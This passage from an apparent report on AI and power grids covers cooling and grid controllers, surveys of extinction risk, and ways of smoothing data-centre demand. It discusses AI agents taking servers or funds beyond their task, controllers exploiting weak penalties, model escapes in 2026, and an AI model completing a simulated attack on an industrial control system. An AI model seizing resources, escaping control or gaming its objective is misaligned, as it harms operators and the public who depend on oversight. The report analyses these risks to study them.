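A better experiment would give many agents the same task, but give some enough computing time and others too little. All of them could reach an unguarded pool of servers or a funded account that belonged to someone else. If agents took the extra resources only when they were short, researchers could attribute this to eagerness to finish the task. Taking them despite having enough, or keeping them after the task was done, would be much stronger evidence for the theory. As a control, some agents should find an equally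 accessible resource that they could not use for anything, since an agent may simply try whatever it comes across.

It would be difficult to test separately whether agents seek electricity. An agent that rents a server normally pays an hourly price that includes power, so it has no reason to seek electricity itself. Researchers would need to put the agent in charge of something with its own power budget, such as a simulated data centre, and see whether it exceeded its share when other users needed power.

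## Tests and field use of AI in charge of physical equipment

Some AI systems already run equipment that uses a lot of electricity, including the cooling plants of data centres. Most are narrow controllers that read sensors and choose settings such as water temperature or fan speed. These controllers can't write code or browse the web, so they are very unlikely to escape, but a bad setting can still damage machines or endanger people.

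### Data-centre cooling

In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre staff. It cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review (2018). But following the recommendations took staff too much effort, so Google let a new version change the settings itself at several data centres.

Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe how it worked. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The system then chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that stayed within the safety limits. Google restricted it in several ways:

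- Data-centre operators set the limits. Google deliberately kept them narrow at first, which gave up some of the possible savings.
- The AI system checked each action against these limits, and a separate control system at the data centre checked it again before carrying it out.
- The AI system estimated its confidence in each possible action and discarded those with low confidence.
- Operators could take over at any time and return the plant to conventional rules. If the AI system broke a safety limit, the plant switched to a neutral state automatically.

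Energy use per unit of cooling was 12% below its earlier level when the AI system took control, and about 30% below that earlier level nine months later. In winter, the AI system learned to produce colder water than usual, which surprised the operators but saved energy.

These are Google's own figures, and they cover only cooling. If cooling uses a tenth of a site's electricity, cutting that use by 30% saves 3% of the total. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted the earlier 40% claim because nobody had peer-reviewed or reproduced it. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the safeguards activated, which would be better evidence of safety than the savings are.

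### Trials in buildings

DeepMind and Google later tested a similar controller with Trane, a company that makes building-management systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports trials at a university and at a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the learning controller and Trane's existing one ran the cooling on alternate days. In hours with similar weather and cooling demand, the learning controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

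Because both controllers ran the same building in the same season, this comparison is much better evidence than one with the previous year. The savings were smaller in hot weather with high demand, when the equipment was running near its maximum and the controller had few options. Such a controller may therefore help the grid least when power is scarcest.

More recent field results are also positive but cover few buildings. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of two controllers, each run for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. One learned how to run the heat pump from past data and continued to adapt. The other planned ahead with a fixed model of the house that engineers had tuned. The learning controller saved 20.9% and the planning controller 18.1%, but the uncertainty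 ranges were so wide that either could have been better. The learning controller also kept the house cooler, and the occupants reported discomfort three times, so part of its saving may have come from less heating.

Before this trial, Mulayim and colleagues knew of published field tests of learning controllers in homes totalling only 43 days. They also describe a comparison in a commercial building where failures often came from communication errors between systems, not from the control algorithms. For data centres, *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites savings of 14–21% from a learning controller in a working facility in 2025. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* concludes that evidence from real deployments has not kept up with the algorithms.

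### How a controller can do harm without malice

A controller optimizes the objective its designers wrote down, which may leave out something they care about. Side effects are changes a system causes in its surroundings that its objective doesn't account for. A cooling controller that minimizes only electricity use might evaporate scarce water, or wear out a compressor by starting it too often.

Suppose a controller can run a data centre's cooling at three settings, and the room should stay below 27 °C. Its designers reward it only for low energy use, so it turns the cooling off. They then add a penalty for each degree above the limit, so the controller chooses the setting with the lowest total of power and penalty. The numbers in the table are invented.

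| Setting | Power | Room temperature | Total with no penalty | Total at 10 per degree | Total at 40 per degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0 kW | 45 °C | **0** | 180 | 720 |
| Low | 100 kW | 30 °C | 100 | **130** | 220 |
| Full | 200 kW | 24 °C | 200 | 200 | **200** |

With a penalty of 10 per degree, the controller runs the cooling on low and leaves the room three degrees too hot indefinitely. It keeps the room within the limit only if the penalty exceeds about 33 per degree. The algorithm is working correctly, but the designers set the penalty low enough that saving 100 kW outweighs three degrees of overheating.

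In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) simulated a heat pump in a Brussels house. They tested twelve penalties for leaving the comfortable temperature range, and a version that treated the range as a strict limit. At the highest penalty, the choice among three algorithms changed energy use by at most 2%, while replacing the penalty with the strict limit changed it by 7–33%. As the penalty rose, the energy needed to avoid one more degree-hour of discomfort grew about a hundredfold, which gives an owner who wants savings a reason to set the penalty low.

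Equipment can't always meet a strict limit. The simulated house had no cooling, so on a warm day no setting would have kept it within the temperature range. Liebeskind and colleagues therefore had to implement even the strict limit as a very large penalty.

A controller can also save a lot of energy while leaving the people inside uncomfortable. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) tested learning controllers in simulated homes. One cut energy use by 27.6% but left some part of the home outside 20–26 °C for 37.8% of the time. Another saved only 2.4% and left some part outside that range for 15.4% of the time. The conventional controller they were compared with was worse than either, at 46.6%, so both learning controllers look better than they would against a stronger baseline.

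Designers can add more limits, but only ones they think of. Luo and colleagues found that a building manager can easily judge whether a particular situation is acceptable but struggles to list every unacceptable one in advance. Their controller ended up with 59 limits on its actions and 24 on future sensor readings. Some limits conflicted, at times leaving no permitted action, and the engineers then had to work out with the managers which limits were necessary.

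### Learning by trying things

Harm can also come from exploration, in which a learning system tries an action to learn its effects. If the controller in the example picks a setting at random in 5% of its five-minute steps, it will do so about 14 times a day and turn the cooling off in about five of those steps. Unlike a video game, which can be restarted after a bad move, an overheated server may not recover. Safe exploration means learning which actions work without trying any that could cause serious damage.

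A controller can avoid experiments by learning from a building's past records, but it may learn very little from them. Luo and colleagues' records came from a conventional controller that followed fixed rules, so many settings never changed. A model trained on these records often predicted energy use from the conditions alone, which made it useless for choosing settings. The researchers got more varied data by letting the learning controller try different actions in the real buildings.

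To limit the risk, the controller filtered its options before each decision. It generated 100,000 possible actions that satisfied all the fixed limits, then removed those that its model predicted would push future sensor readings past a limit. It usually took the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, and occasionally one whose effect was less certain. This method guarantees that actions satisfy the fixed limits, but not that sensor readings stay within theirs, since the predictions can be wrong. In one of the trials, the controller kept to the limits on sensor readings about as often as the conventional controller did.

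*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the system may only have predicted the outcomes of possible actions and chosen the best one. Luo and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google, describe their own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to that system. For safety, this distinction matters less than whether the controller tries uncertain actions on real equipment. Google says its system discarded such actions.

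### Power grids in simulation

A building warms up slowly, which gives people time to correct a mistake. Mistakes on a grid can spread much faster, because an overloaded line may disconnect and shift its power onto other lines. Researchers therefore test learning controllers for grids mainly in simulation.

Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, worked with grid operators from France, Britain and Germany to build a set of tests in which a controller has to keep a power grid running for a simulated month. Every five minutes, the controller can reroute power through the substations or change the output of generators. The run ends early if the grid can't meet demand or breaks into separate parts.

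On a small grid with 14 substations, the best algorithm lasted 74% of the month. With an added rule that left the grid alone while every line was below 95% of its capacity, it lasted 99%. On the grids with 36 or 118 substations, no algorithm lasted more than 29% of the month, or about nine days, even with such rules. Some of these larger grids also had random line failures, so size isn't the only reason for the difference. The researchers used standard algorithms and limited training to 48 hours. A specialised controller could probably do better.

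Marchesini and colleagues also tried to train one algorithm to stay within safety limits on the small grid by penalising it for overloads, unmet demand and disconnected areas. It performed poorly and overloaded lines more severely than the versions without safety limits. They suspect that the limits made the task too hard to learn. Building a limit into the training objective doesn't ensure that the trained controller will stay within it. The rule about leaving the grid alone was more reliable because ordinary software applied it, whatever the algorithm had learned.

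### Driverless cars in a power cut

Asking a person for help is a good safeguard only if someone has time to answer. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the local utility's customers. Many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reports that some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other cars to swerve around them.

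Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation before crossing. On the day of the power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service and brought its cars back to their depots in waves. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks. This may have made it harder for the cars to reach remote staff, although Waymo attributes the backlog only to the number of requests.

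Such a system can quickly become overloaded. If 500 cars each request help once an hour and each request takes a minute, about eight people can handle them. If every car requests help ten times an hour, the company needs more than 80. Stopping to ask is sensible for one car, but it can overwhelm the staff when hundreds do it at once. Virginia's data centres caused a similar problem when their individual efforts to protect themselves combined to disturb the grid. Google's cooling system had a more robust fallback, because conventional rules at the site could take over without waiting for a person or relying on a connection.

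Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology at Stanford University, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's software and remote staff treat each car separately. Waymo's main remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce requests to remote staff, but it also removes a check that Waymo had introduced as a precaution. Axios warns that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could be dangerous in an earthquake, flood or fire, when clear streets are most needed.

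### When language models give the commands

A narrow controller chooses from a fixed set of actions, so engineers can limit each one. A language-model agent can combine tools in ways nobody listed, and its behaviour depends on the wording of its instructions. It can also use information that a narrow controller can't, such as a repair crew's report or a customer's complaint.

Language models are unreliable at the calculations that grid operators need, so developers usually leave them to conventional software. In *GridMind* (2025), the model plans in words, calls a solver for every number and interprets the results after software has checked them. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) found that this worked well for calculating power flows and scheduling car charging. The agents preserved the solver's result in every case, while language models without a solver sometimes failed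 badly. An agent that had to repair faulty grid models left some unsolved.

The 2026 review *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* finds that developers often check whether an agent's final plan is feasible but do not prove that the agent can't take a dangerous step on the way. It adds that existing tests do not fully cover cascading failures, corrupted sensor data or malicious instructions.

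The most detailed evidence comes from *FLARE* (Subrahmanyam and Choudhary, 2026), which asked language-model agents to restore power after a simulated fault on a local grid. Protective switches had already isolated the damaged section, and the agent had to reconnect healthy areas through other lines. The agent worked from sensor readings, customer calls and fault indicators, some of which were missing or wrong. A separate program, called a guard, simulated each proposed connection and blocked it if it would overload equipment or break another limit.

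Subrahmanyam and Choudhary scored each attempt from 0 (as good as the best plan they had found) to 1 (no better than doing nothing). All five models matched the best plan at least half the time. However, the lowest score among each model's worst 5% of attempts ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 across the models. When the information was noisy, an idealised conventional restoration program averaged 0.054 and the best language model averaged 0.089.

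Of the 15,706 actions the guard blocked, 96.4% would have broken a physical limit, most often by overloading equipment, so few of the blocks were unnecessary. In the main test, the agents proposed an unsafe action about once in every five or six attempts. The guard could read the true state of the simulated grid, but a utility's guard would depend on sensors that might be wrong in the same way as the agent's information.

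The models were small, with 3 to 24 billion weights, so the results may not apply to the leading models of 2026. Scores also varied with the wording of the instructions, which is another reason for caution. Shortening the instructions to a bare description of the permitted commands worsened one model's average score by 0.67 but slightly improved another's. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary conclude that their results support further evaluation but not autonomous operation.

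Language models can also attack physical equipment. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network was small and undefended. An agent that already runs a plant wouldn't need to break in, so an outsider might find it easier to mislead the agent than to attack the plant directly. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* reports that systematic security tests of power-system agents are largely missing. It recommends giving agents only the access they need and requiring explicit authorisation for high-impact actions.

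## Surveys and forecasts of how likely the harms are

Electricity demand forecasters can count chip orders and data centers under construction, then compare their forecasts with meter readings. Nobody can do this for a permanent loss of control over an AI system, because none has happened, so estimates of that risk are mostly expert opinion.

### Electricity demand in 2030

The IEA expects the world's data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, roughly twice the 2025 total and about 3% of all electricity. Its central projection a year earlier was 945 TWh, and it barely changed despite a surge in investment. The IEA attributes this to shortages that limit how fast companies can build. For example, the memory used in AI chips will probably stay scarce until at least the end of 2027. Once suppliers have expanded, demand could rise well above the central projection after 2030.

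Forecasts for the United States start from different evidence. *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an independent research organisation, starts from projects that developers have announced. Its low case assumes that most sites under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning will be running by 2030. Its high case assumes that all sites in both groups will be running, along with 30% of projects in early planning. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) starts from expected shipments of computing equipment and the power each device uses.

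The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions and later checks them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), one of its surveys, reports that the median expert expected AI alone to use 7% of American electricity by 2030, about seven times its share at the time.

| Forecast for 2030 | What it covers | Energy | Share of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | Data centres worldwide | 950 TWh | about 3% |
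| EPRI | US data centres | 380–790 TWh | 9–17% |
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | US data centres | 649 TWh (521–843) | 11.8% (9.5–15.3%) |
| *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* | AI in the US | not given | 7% |

The percentages are hard to compare because the forecasts assume different totals for American electricity use. The laboratory's figures imply about 5,500 TWh and EPRI's imply 4,200 to 4,600 TWh, so EPRI has the highest percentage even though the laboratory has the highest energy figure. The laboratory's central estimate would be 14% of EPRI's upper total of 4,600 TWh.

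The American and global forecasts are also hard to reconcile. If the United States kept its 2024 share of 45%, it would use about 430 of the IEA's 950 TWh. The laboratory's central estimate for the United States is 649 TWh, or 68% of the IEA's world total. Unless the American share rises that far, at least one of the forecasts is wrong.

The laboratory also tested which assumptions matter most. Assuming more AI chips added only 15 TWh to its central estimate, while assuming that AI servers run harder and use more power when idle added 133 TWh. Companies publish very little about how hard their servers run or how much power they use when idle, so an outside estimate could be far off even if its chip count is correct.

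The expert panel's 7% agrees fairly well with other work. S&P Global reports that EPRI and Epoch AI estimated that American AI would need more than 50 GW by 2030, up from 5 GW. At 80% load, 50 GW of capacity would use 350 TWh a year, or 6–8% of the totals above. This agreement is weaker support than an independent estimate would be, since many panellists had probably read such reports before they answered.

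These totals exclude the effects of using AI. The IEA estimates that economic growth caused by AI could raise the world's energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, while well-documented uses of AI could save 3% of final energy consumption if companies adopted them widely. Electricity is about a fifth of final energy, so these indirect effects could be larger than the data centres' own consumption. Koomey and Masanet, who study the energy use of computing, warn that such effects are deeply uncertain and could raise or lower energy use.

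### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills predicted in *Forbes* that the internet and the digital economy would use half of America's electricity within a decade. More than 25 years later, all the country's data centres together use 4–5% of its electricity.

Energy use can stay almost flat even while computing grows quickly. In 2020, Eric Masanet and colleagues reported in *Science* that data centres worldwide used only about 6% more energy in 2018 than in 2010, although computing grew by about 550%. The energy needed for each unit of computing fell by about 84% over that period, an average of 20% a year.

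Much of that improvement came from one-time changes. Companies moved work from small server rooms to large, efficient data centres, ran several jobs on machines that had been mostly idle, and used less energy for cooling. A modern site whose cooling and other overheads add 20% to the energy it uses for computing could save at most a sixth of its total energy by eliminating those overheads.

The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet data centres' total consumption has kept rising. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released an efficient model in early 2025, the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2025) noted that such innovations could substantially reduce future demand. A year later, EPRI raised its demand projections by about 60% from their 2024 level, mainly because developers had announced and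 started many new projects.

The failed 1999 forecast is a good reason to distrust long extrapolations. It matters less for forecasts to 2030, because many of the buildings and chips involved are already under construction or on order. EPRI's forecast stops at 2030 because later demand depends on projects nobody has announced yet.

### Requests for power that may never be used

Grid planners care most about peak demand, and their forecasts of its growth have risen even faster. NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* projects that North America's summer peak will grow by 224 GW in ten years. The projection was 55 GW in the 2022 edition, 80 GW in 2023 and 132 GW in 2024. Utility Dive reports that new data centres account for most of the latest increase and that winter peaks would rise by 246 GW.

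Power Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources* notes that the assessment uses projections the industry compiled in mid-2025. Such projections depend partly on requests for grid connections, and a developer can apply to several utilities for a single project. If a developer applies to five utilities for one 500 MW data centre and each includes the full request, their forecasts for the project add up to 2,500 MW. If the site peaks at 70% of its connection, actual peak demand is 350 MW, about a seventh of the forecast.

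Even a grid connection request for a real site can overstate near-term demand. The IEA finds that developers often request larger connections than their data centres need at first, and EPRI advises against treating announced capacity as a forecast of near-term peaks. Forecasters can correct for this by counting only a fraction of early-stage projects, as EPRI does, but they have to guess the fraction.

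Peak demand has recently grown much more slowly than in NERC's ten-year projection. NERC expected a summer peak of about 865 GW in 2026, up from 842 GW in 2023, according to Utility Dive's *Data center interconnection delays complicate demand forecasting*. That is less than 8 GW a year, while the projection requires an average of 22 GW a year. The projection could still be right, because many large sites will open later, but growth would have to speed up a lot. The consultancy Grid Strategies argues in its *2025 LTRA Review* that NERC's assessment is too pessimistic and that data centres may need significantly less power than expected.

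The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) reports that forecasters in Texas expect the state's annual electricity demand to more than double between 2025 and 2035. Utilities have to decide whether to build for that demand well before they can know how much of it will appear. If they build too much, customers pay for unused power stations, and if they build too little, customers risk running short of power in a heatwave.

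A demand forecast doesn't give the probability of a blackout. NERC says that PJM, Texas, the central United States and parts of the Pacific Northwest face a high risk of insufficient reserves, but this judgement is about spare capacity and doesn't cover load losses like Virginia's, which happened while supply was adequate.

### What AI researchers expect

The research organisation AI Impacts has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. In the 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 1,321 people answered one version of a question about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

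AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that the median doubled to 10%. The doubling probably exaggerates the change in opinion. People tend to answer with round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so the median can jump between them when only a few people change their minds. The mean rose by about two points, to 18.3%.

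Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more, and he concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. One of his readers replied that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for very similar policies, since both are far too high. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which independent experts wrote for governments, also describes wide disagreement about how likely loss of control is.

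Only about 10% of the 19,874 invitations received a response. Of those who answered the questions on extreme outcomes, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%. If only 30% of nonrespondents held that view, the share among everyone invited would be about 32%. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew its names from. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts argues that critics underestimate how robust its methods are, partly because it had described them too briefly.

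### How wording and selection change the answer

Wording affected forecasts in the same survey. Researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. A machine that can do every task should be able to do nearly every job, so the definitions alone don't easily explain the 56-year gap. Such differences in wording can probably also change estimates of the probability of extinction severalfold.

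Readers can also misunderstand what a survey asked. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines that reported the 2023 results as a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The headlines left out that the question also covered disempowerment, which people could survive. The question also included harm from people misusing AI, so the answers are not estimates of the risk from escape or loss of control alone.

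The Forecasting Research Institute corrected a report on its own panel for a related reason. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the error came from a question that asked panellists to predict other experts' judgement. A panellist who expects most experts to call AI progress rapid may disagree with them, so the answer to such a question is not the panellist's own forecast.

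Who is asked can matter even more than how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used a version of the AI Impacts question to survey people who had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject at Harvard. Their median answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. Slightly different wording and advances in AI since then may explain some of the gap, but people who worry about AI are also more likely to attend such an event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that surveys of researchers can be biased the other way, because people who are optimistic about a field are more likely to work in it.

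*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed 241 models from 33 developers. The typical answer matched the latest median among researchers, but the models had probably learned it from published surveys, so it adds no independent evidence.

### Warnings from inside AI companies

Several people who work or have worked at leading AI companies have published much higher estimates. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with humanity's future. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that his colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects other estimates. SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí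 lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports on a series of interviews with staff.

| Source of the estimate | Probability | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | ten years | none given |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | at least 10% | none given | none given |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | none given | none given |
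| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | reportedly 70% | three years | no regulation or coordinated slowdown |

All four estimates concern human extinction, but they can't be averaged. Williams's, for example, applies only if neither governments nor companies act. If there were an even chance that they would act, and their action removed the danger completely, his overall estimate would be half as high, at 35%.

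The people in the interviews are not a representative sample either. Palisade Research, the non-profit that made the series, found them through its own contacts, and many work on safety. Staff at AI companies may know about capabilities that outsiders haven't seen, but they have reasons to exaggerate or play down the risk. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

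Some assessments have changed since the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. In November, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, predicted an "intelligence explosion" in 2027 after all in the title of an update, according to the references in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). This forecast is about how fast AI will improve, so it affects the estimated danger only if safeguards fail to keep up.

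The researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey answered 19 months before the attack, so their 10% can't reflect it. In a newer survey, reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. This shows considerable concern, but a person could want a slowdown whether they put the risk at 2% or 50%.

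In a *Politico* poll of 2,100 American adults, 63% saw a real risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 17% thought it almost certain, according to the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*. The poll took place in mid-September, within days of Coxon's resignation and a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for slower development, so the answers may partly reflect that week's news.

### Developers' ratings and dated predictions

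Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low" in its system card of September 2026, a document that describes a model's tests and risks. This rating and Hubinger's estimate could both be right, because the rating concerns existing models with their current safeguards, while his estimate covers whatever anyone builds in the next ten years.

The rating's main weaknesses are that the company assesses its own product and that "low" has no agreed numerical meaning. If an incident happened, nobody could say whether it proved the rating wrong. Such a rating also becomes outdated quickly because each new model needs a new assessment.

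Kommersant reports that Amodei feared a swarm of runaway models could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months through a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. By the autumn of 2027, people will be able to see whether this has happened. But he gave no probability in that account, so if it hasn't happened, that would be only weak evidence against him.

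The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys have asked about another specific outcome, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, calls these surveys the best attempt its writers know of to estimate the risk. The article's own answer to whether AI will kill everyone is "probably not", though it describes the odds as worryingly high.

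Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that evidence could show them to be wrong. Critics in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* also complain that predictions of extinction lack detail about how software would kill people. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a much more capable AI could trick someone into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a computer scientist with a doctorate in microbiology, thinks such an attempt would probably fail because laboratory work depends on many delicate steps.

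Xing's objection is a good reason to lower estimates for systems near today's level. It is less convincing for a system that could try many times or learn from its failures. Much of the disagreement about extinction therefore concerns how capable future systems will be, which nobody can observe yet.

### Why there is no base rate

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past records of millions of houses. The frequency of fires in those records is the base rate. For a permanent loss of control over AI, the record contains no cases and covers very little time.

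ChatGPT, which made language models widely popular, appeared four years ago. If the risk of a disaster had been the same and independent each year since then, four years without one would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an annual risk of up to 53%. The record is therefore too short to show whether the researchers who say 1% or those who say 25% are closer to the truth. Even a longer record would be weak evidence about future risk, because the systems of 2030 will differ from those of 2026.

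Forecasters have more evidence to use if they divide the path to loss of control into steps. After the escapes of 2026, another is very likely, but no later step, such as a copy that keeps running on outside hardware, is known to have happened. A useful question would be whether, by the end of 2027, any model will run for a month on hardware that its developer neither provided nor controls. The answer would show which forecasters had judged that step well, though someone could predict escapes accurately and still be wrong about extinction.

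## Trials and rules meant to protect the power supply

Load losses in Virginia have already shown that data centres can disturb a power grid. Engineers are testing ways to smooth the power swings of AI training and to cut a data centre's demand when electricity is scarce. American regulators are writing rules to stop data centres from disconnecting from the grid at the same time, but the most important of these were still proposals in December 2026.

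### Keeping chips busy during pauses

Software can hide the pauses in a training run from the grid by giving idle chips useless calculations until the real work continues.

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes such software for NVIDIA's GB200 chips, which the operator had initially limited to 960 watts each. The dummy work could draw up to 800 watts, nearly as much as training. It used only data in the chip's registers, the small stores next to its calculating units, so it needed no extra memory. The software eliminated the pulses on a very large training cluster.

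Dummy work wastes electricity, and the amount depends on how long the chips pause. Suppose a chip draws 960 watts while working and 200 watts while idle, and pauses for a tenth of the time. It averages 884 watts. Dummy work at 800 watts during the pauses adds 60 watts to that average, or about 7%. Across 100,000 chips, that is 6 MW, as much as 5,000 average American homes use. If the chips pause for a fifth of the time, the waste rises to about 15%.

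Software may also fail when it is most needed, since a fault that crashes the training job can crash the dummy work with it. Chip makers can guard against this by building in limits that keep the chip's power draw above a minimum and let it change only gradually. The minimum wastes energy, as dummy work does, and the gradual rise slows the chip after each pause. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by researchers from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, compares software, chip limits and on-site storage and recommends combining them.

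Owners can avoid some of this waste by having jobs pause at different times. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes short, coordinated delays that keep the power swings of separate jobs from adding up, without interrupting running jobs or buying storage. The delays restore some of the variation in timing that ordinary customers provide by chance. They help little at sites where one training run occupies most of the chips, and these sites have the largest swings.

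### Storing power on site

A battery can keep the load on the grid steady by charging when the chips pause and discharging when they resume. *Adaptive Grid-Mode-Aware Hybrid Energy Storage Control for AI Data Center Oscillation Mitigation* (2026) pairs the battery with a supercapacitor, a device that holds less energy but responds faster. The supercapacitor handles the fast swings and the battery handles the slow ones. This also reduces wear on the battery, which would otherwise go through 86,400 small cycles a day if the chips paused once a second.

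The storage a site needs depends much more on how long the pause lasts than on how far the power draw falls. The table shows the energy involved when a 1 GW campus suddenly cuts its draw by 500 MW.

| What the storage has to do | Energy |
|---|---|
| Cover a half-second pause between training steps | 0.07 MWh |
| Spread a sudden stop evenly over 30 seconds | 2.1 MWh |
| Cover a five-minute interruption | 42 MWh |

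*EasyRider* (2026) describes a system of batteries and filters in each rack that spreads millisecond power swings over 30 seconds or more. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) describes a filter built into the power supply. Short pauses therefore look manageable. A long interruption would take about half the energy in a UPS that could run the whole campus for five minutes.

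Data centres already have UPS batteries, but using them to smooth power draw conflicts with their main job of providing backup. A battery needs room to charge if it is to absorb power when a training run stops, so it can't be kept full for an outage. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) adds that UPS batteries typically last only minutes and would struggle on their own to smooth the load of a site drawing hundreds of megawatts. It describes controlling larger batteries for this purpose as an open problem.

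Smoothing can also reduce the swings in a site's demand without helping the grid much. Suppose a data centre's demand has a 100 MW swing that repeats ten times a second and a 10 MW swing that repeats every four seconds. If distant generators on that grid naturally swing against each other every four seconds, the 10 MW swing may do more harm. Storage that removes only the 100 MW swing would leave the 10 MW swing in place. To address this, the hybrid storage system with the supercapacitor estimates the grid's natural rate from measurements and tracks it as it changes.

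### Cutting demand when power is scarce

Power swings last seconds, but a shortage during a heatwave can last all evening, too long for most on-site batteries. The site's owner can instead offer flexible demand, which is electricity use that can be cut or shifted to another time if the grid is short of power.

*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports what it calls the first field demonstration of reducing the power draw of AI workloads on request. On two days in May 2025, software from Emerald AI controlled 256 GPUs at an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. Two local utilities wanted a 25% cut for three hours while their demand peaked, with 15 minutes to ramp down and 15 to ramp back up. The cluster met the target on both days and afterwards stayed below its earlier power draw, so postponed work did not create a second peak.

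The researchers labelled each job with the most it could slow down over three to six hours, which was 0%, 10%, 25% or 50%. The software then lowered the chips' power limits, paused jobs or gave them fewer chips. Over 33 experiments with 212 jobs, every job stayed within its limit. In a re-enactment of a 2020 emergency in California, the cluster cut its power draw by 15%, and then by another 10% when the emergency got worse.

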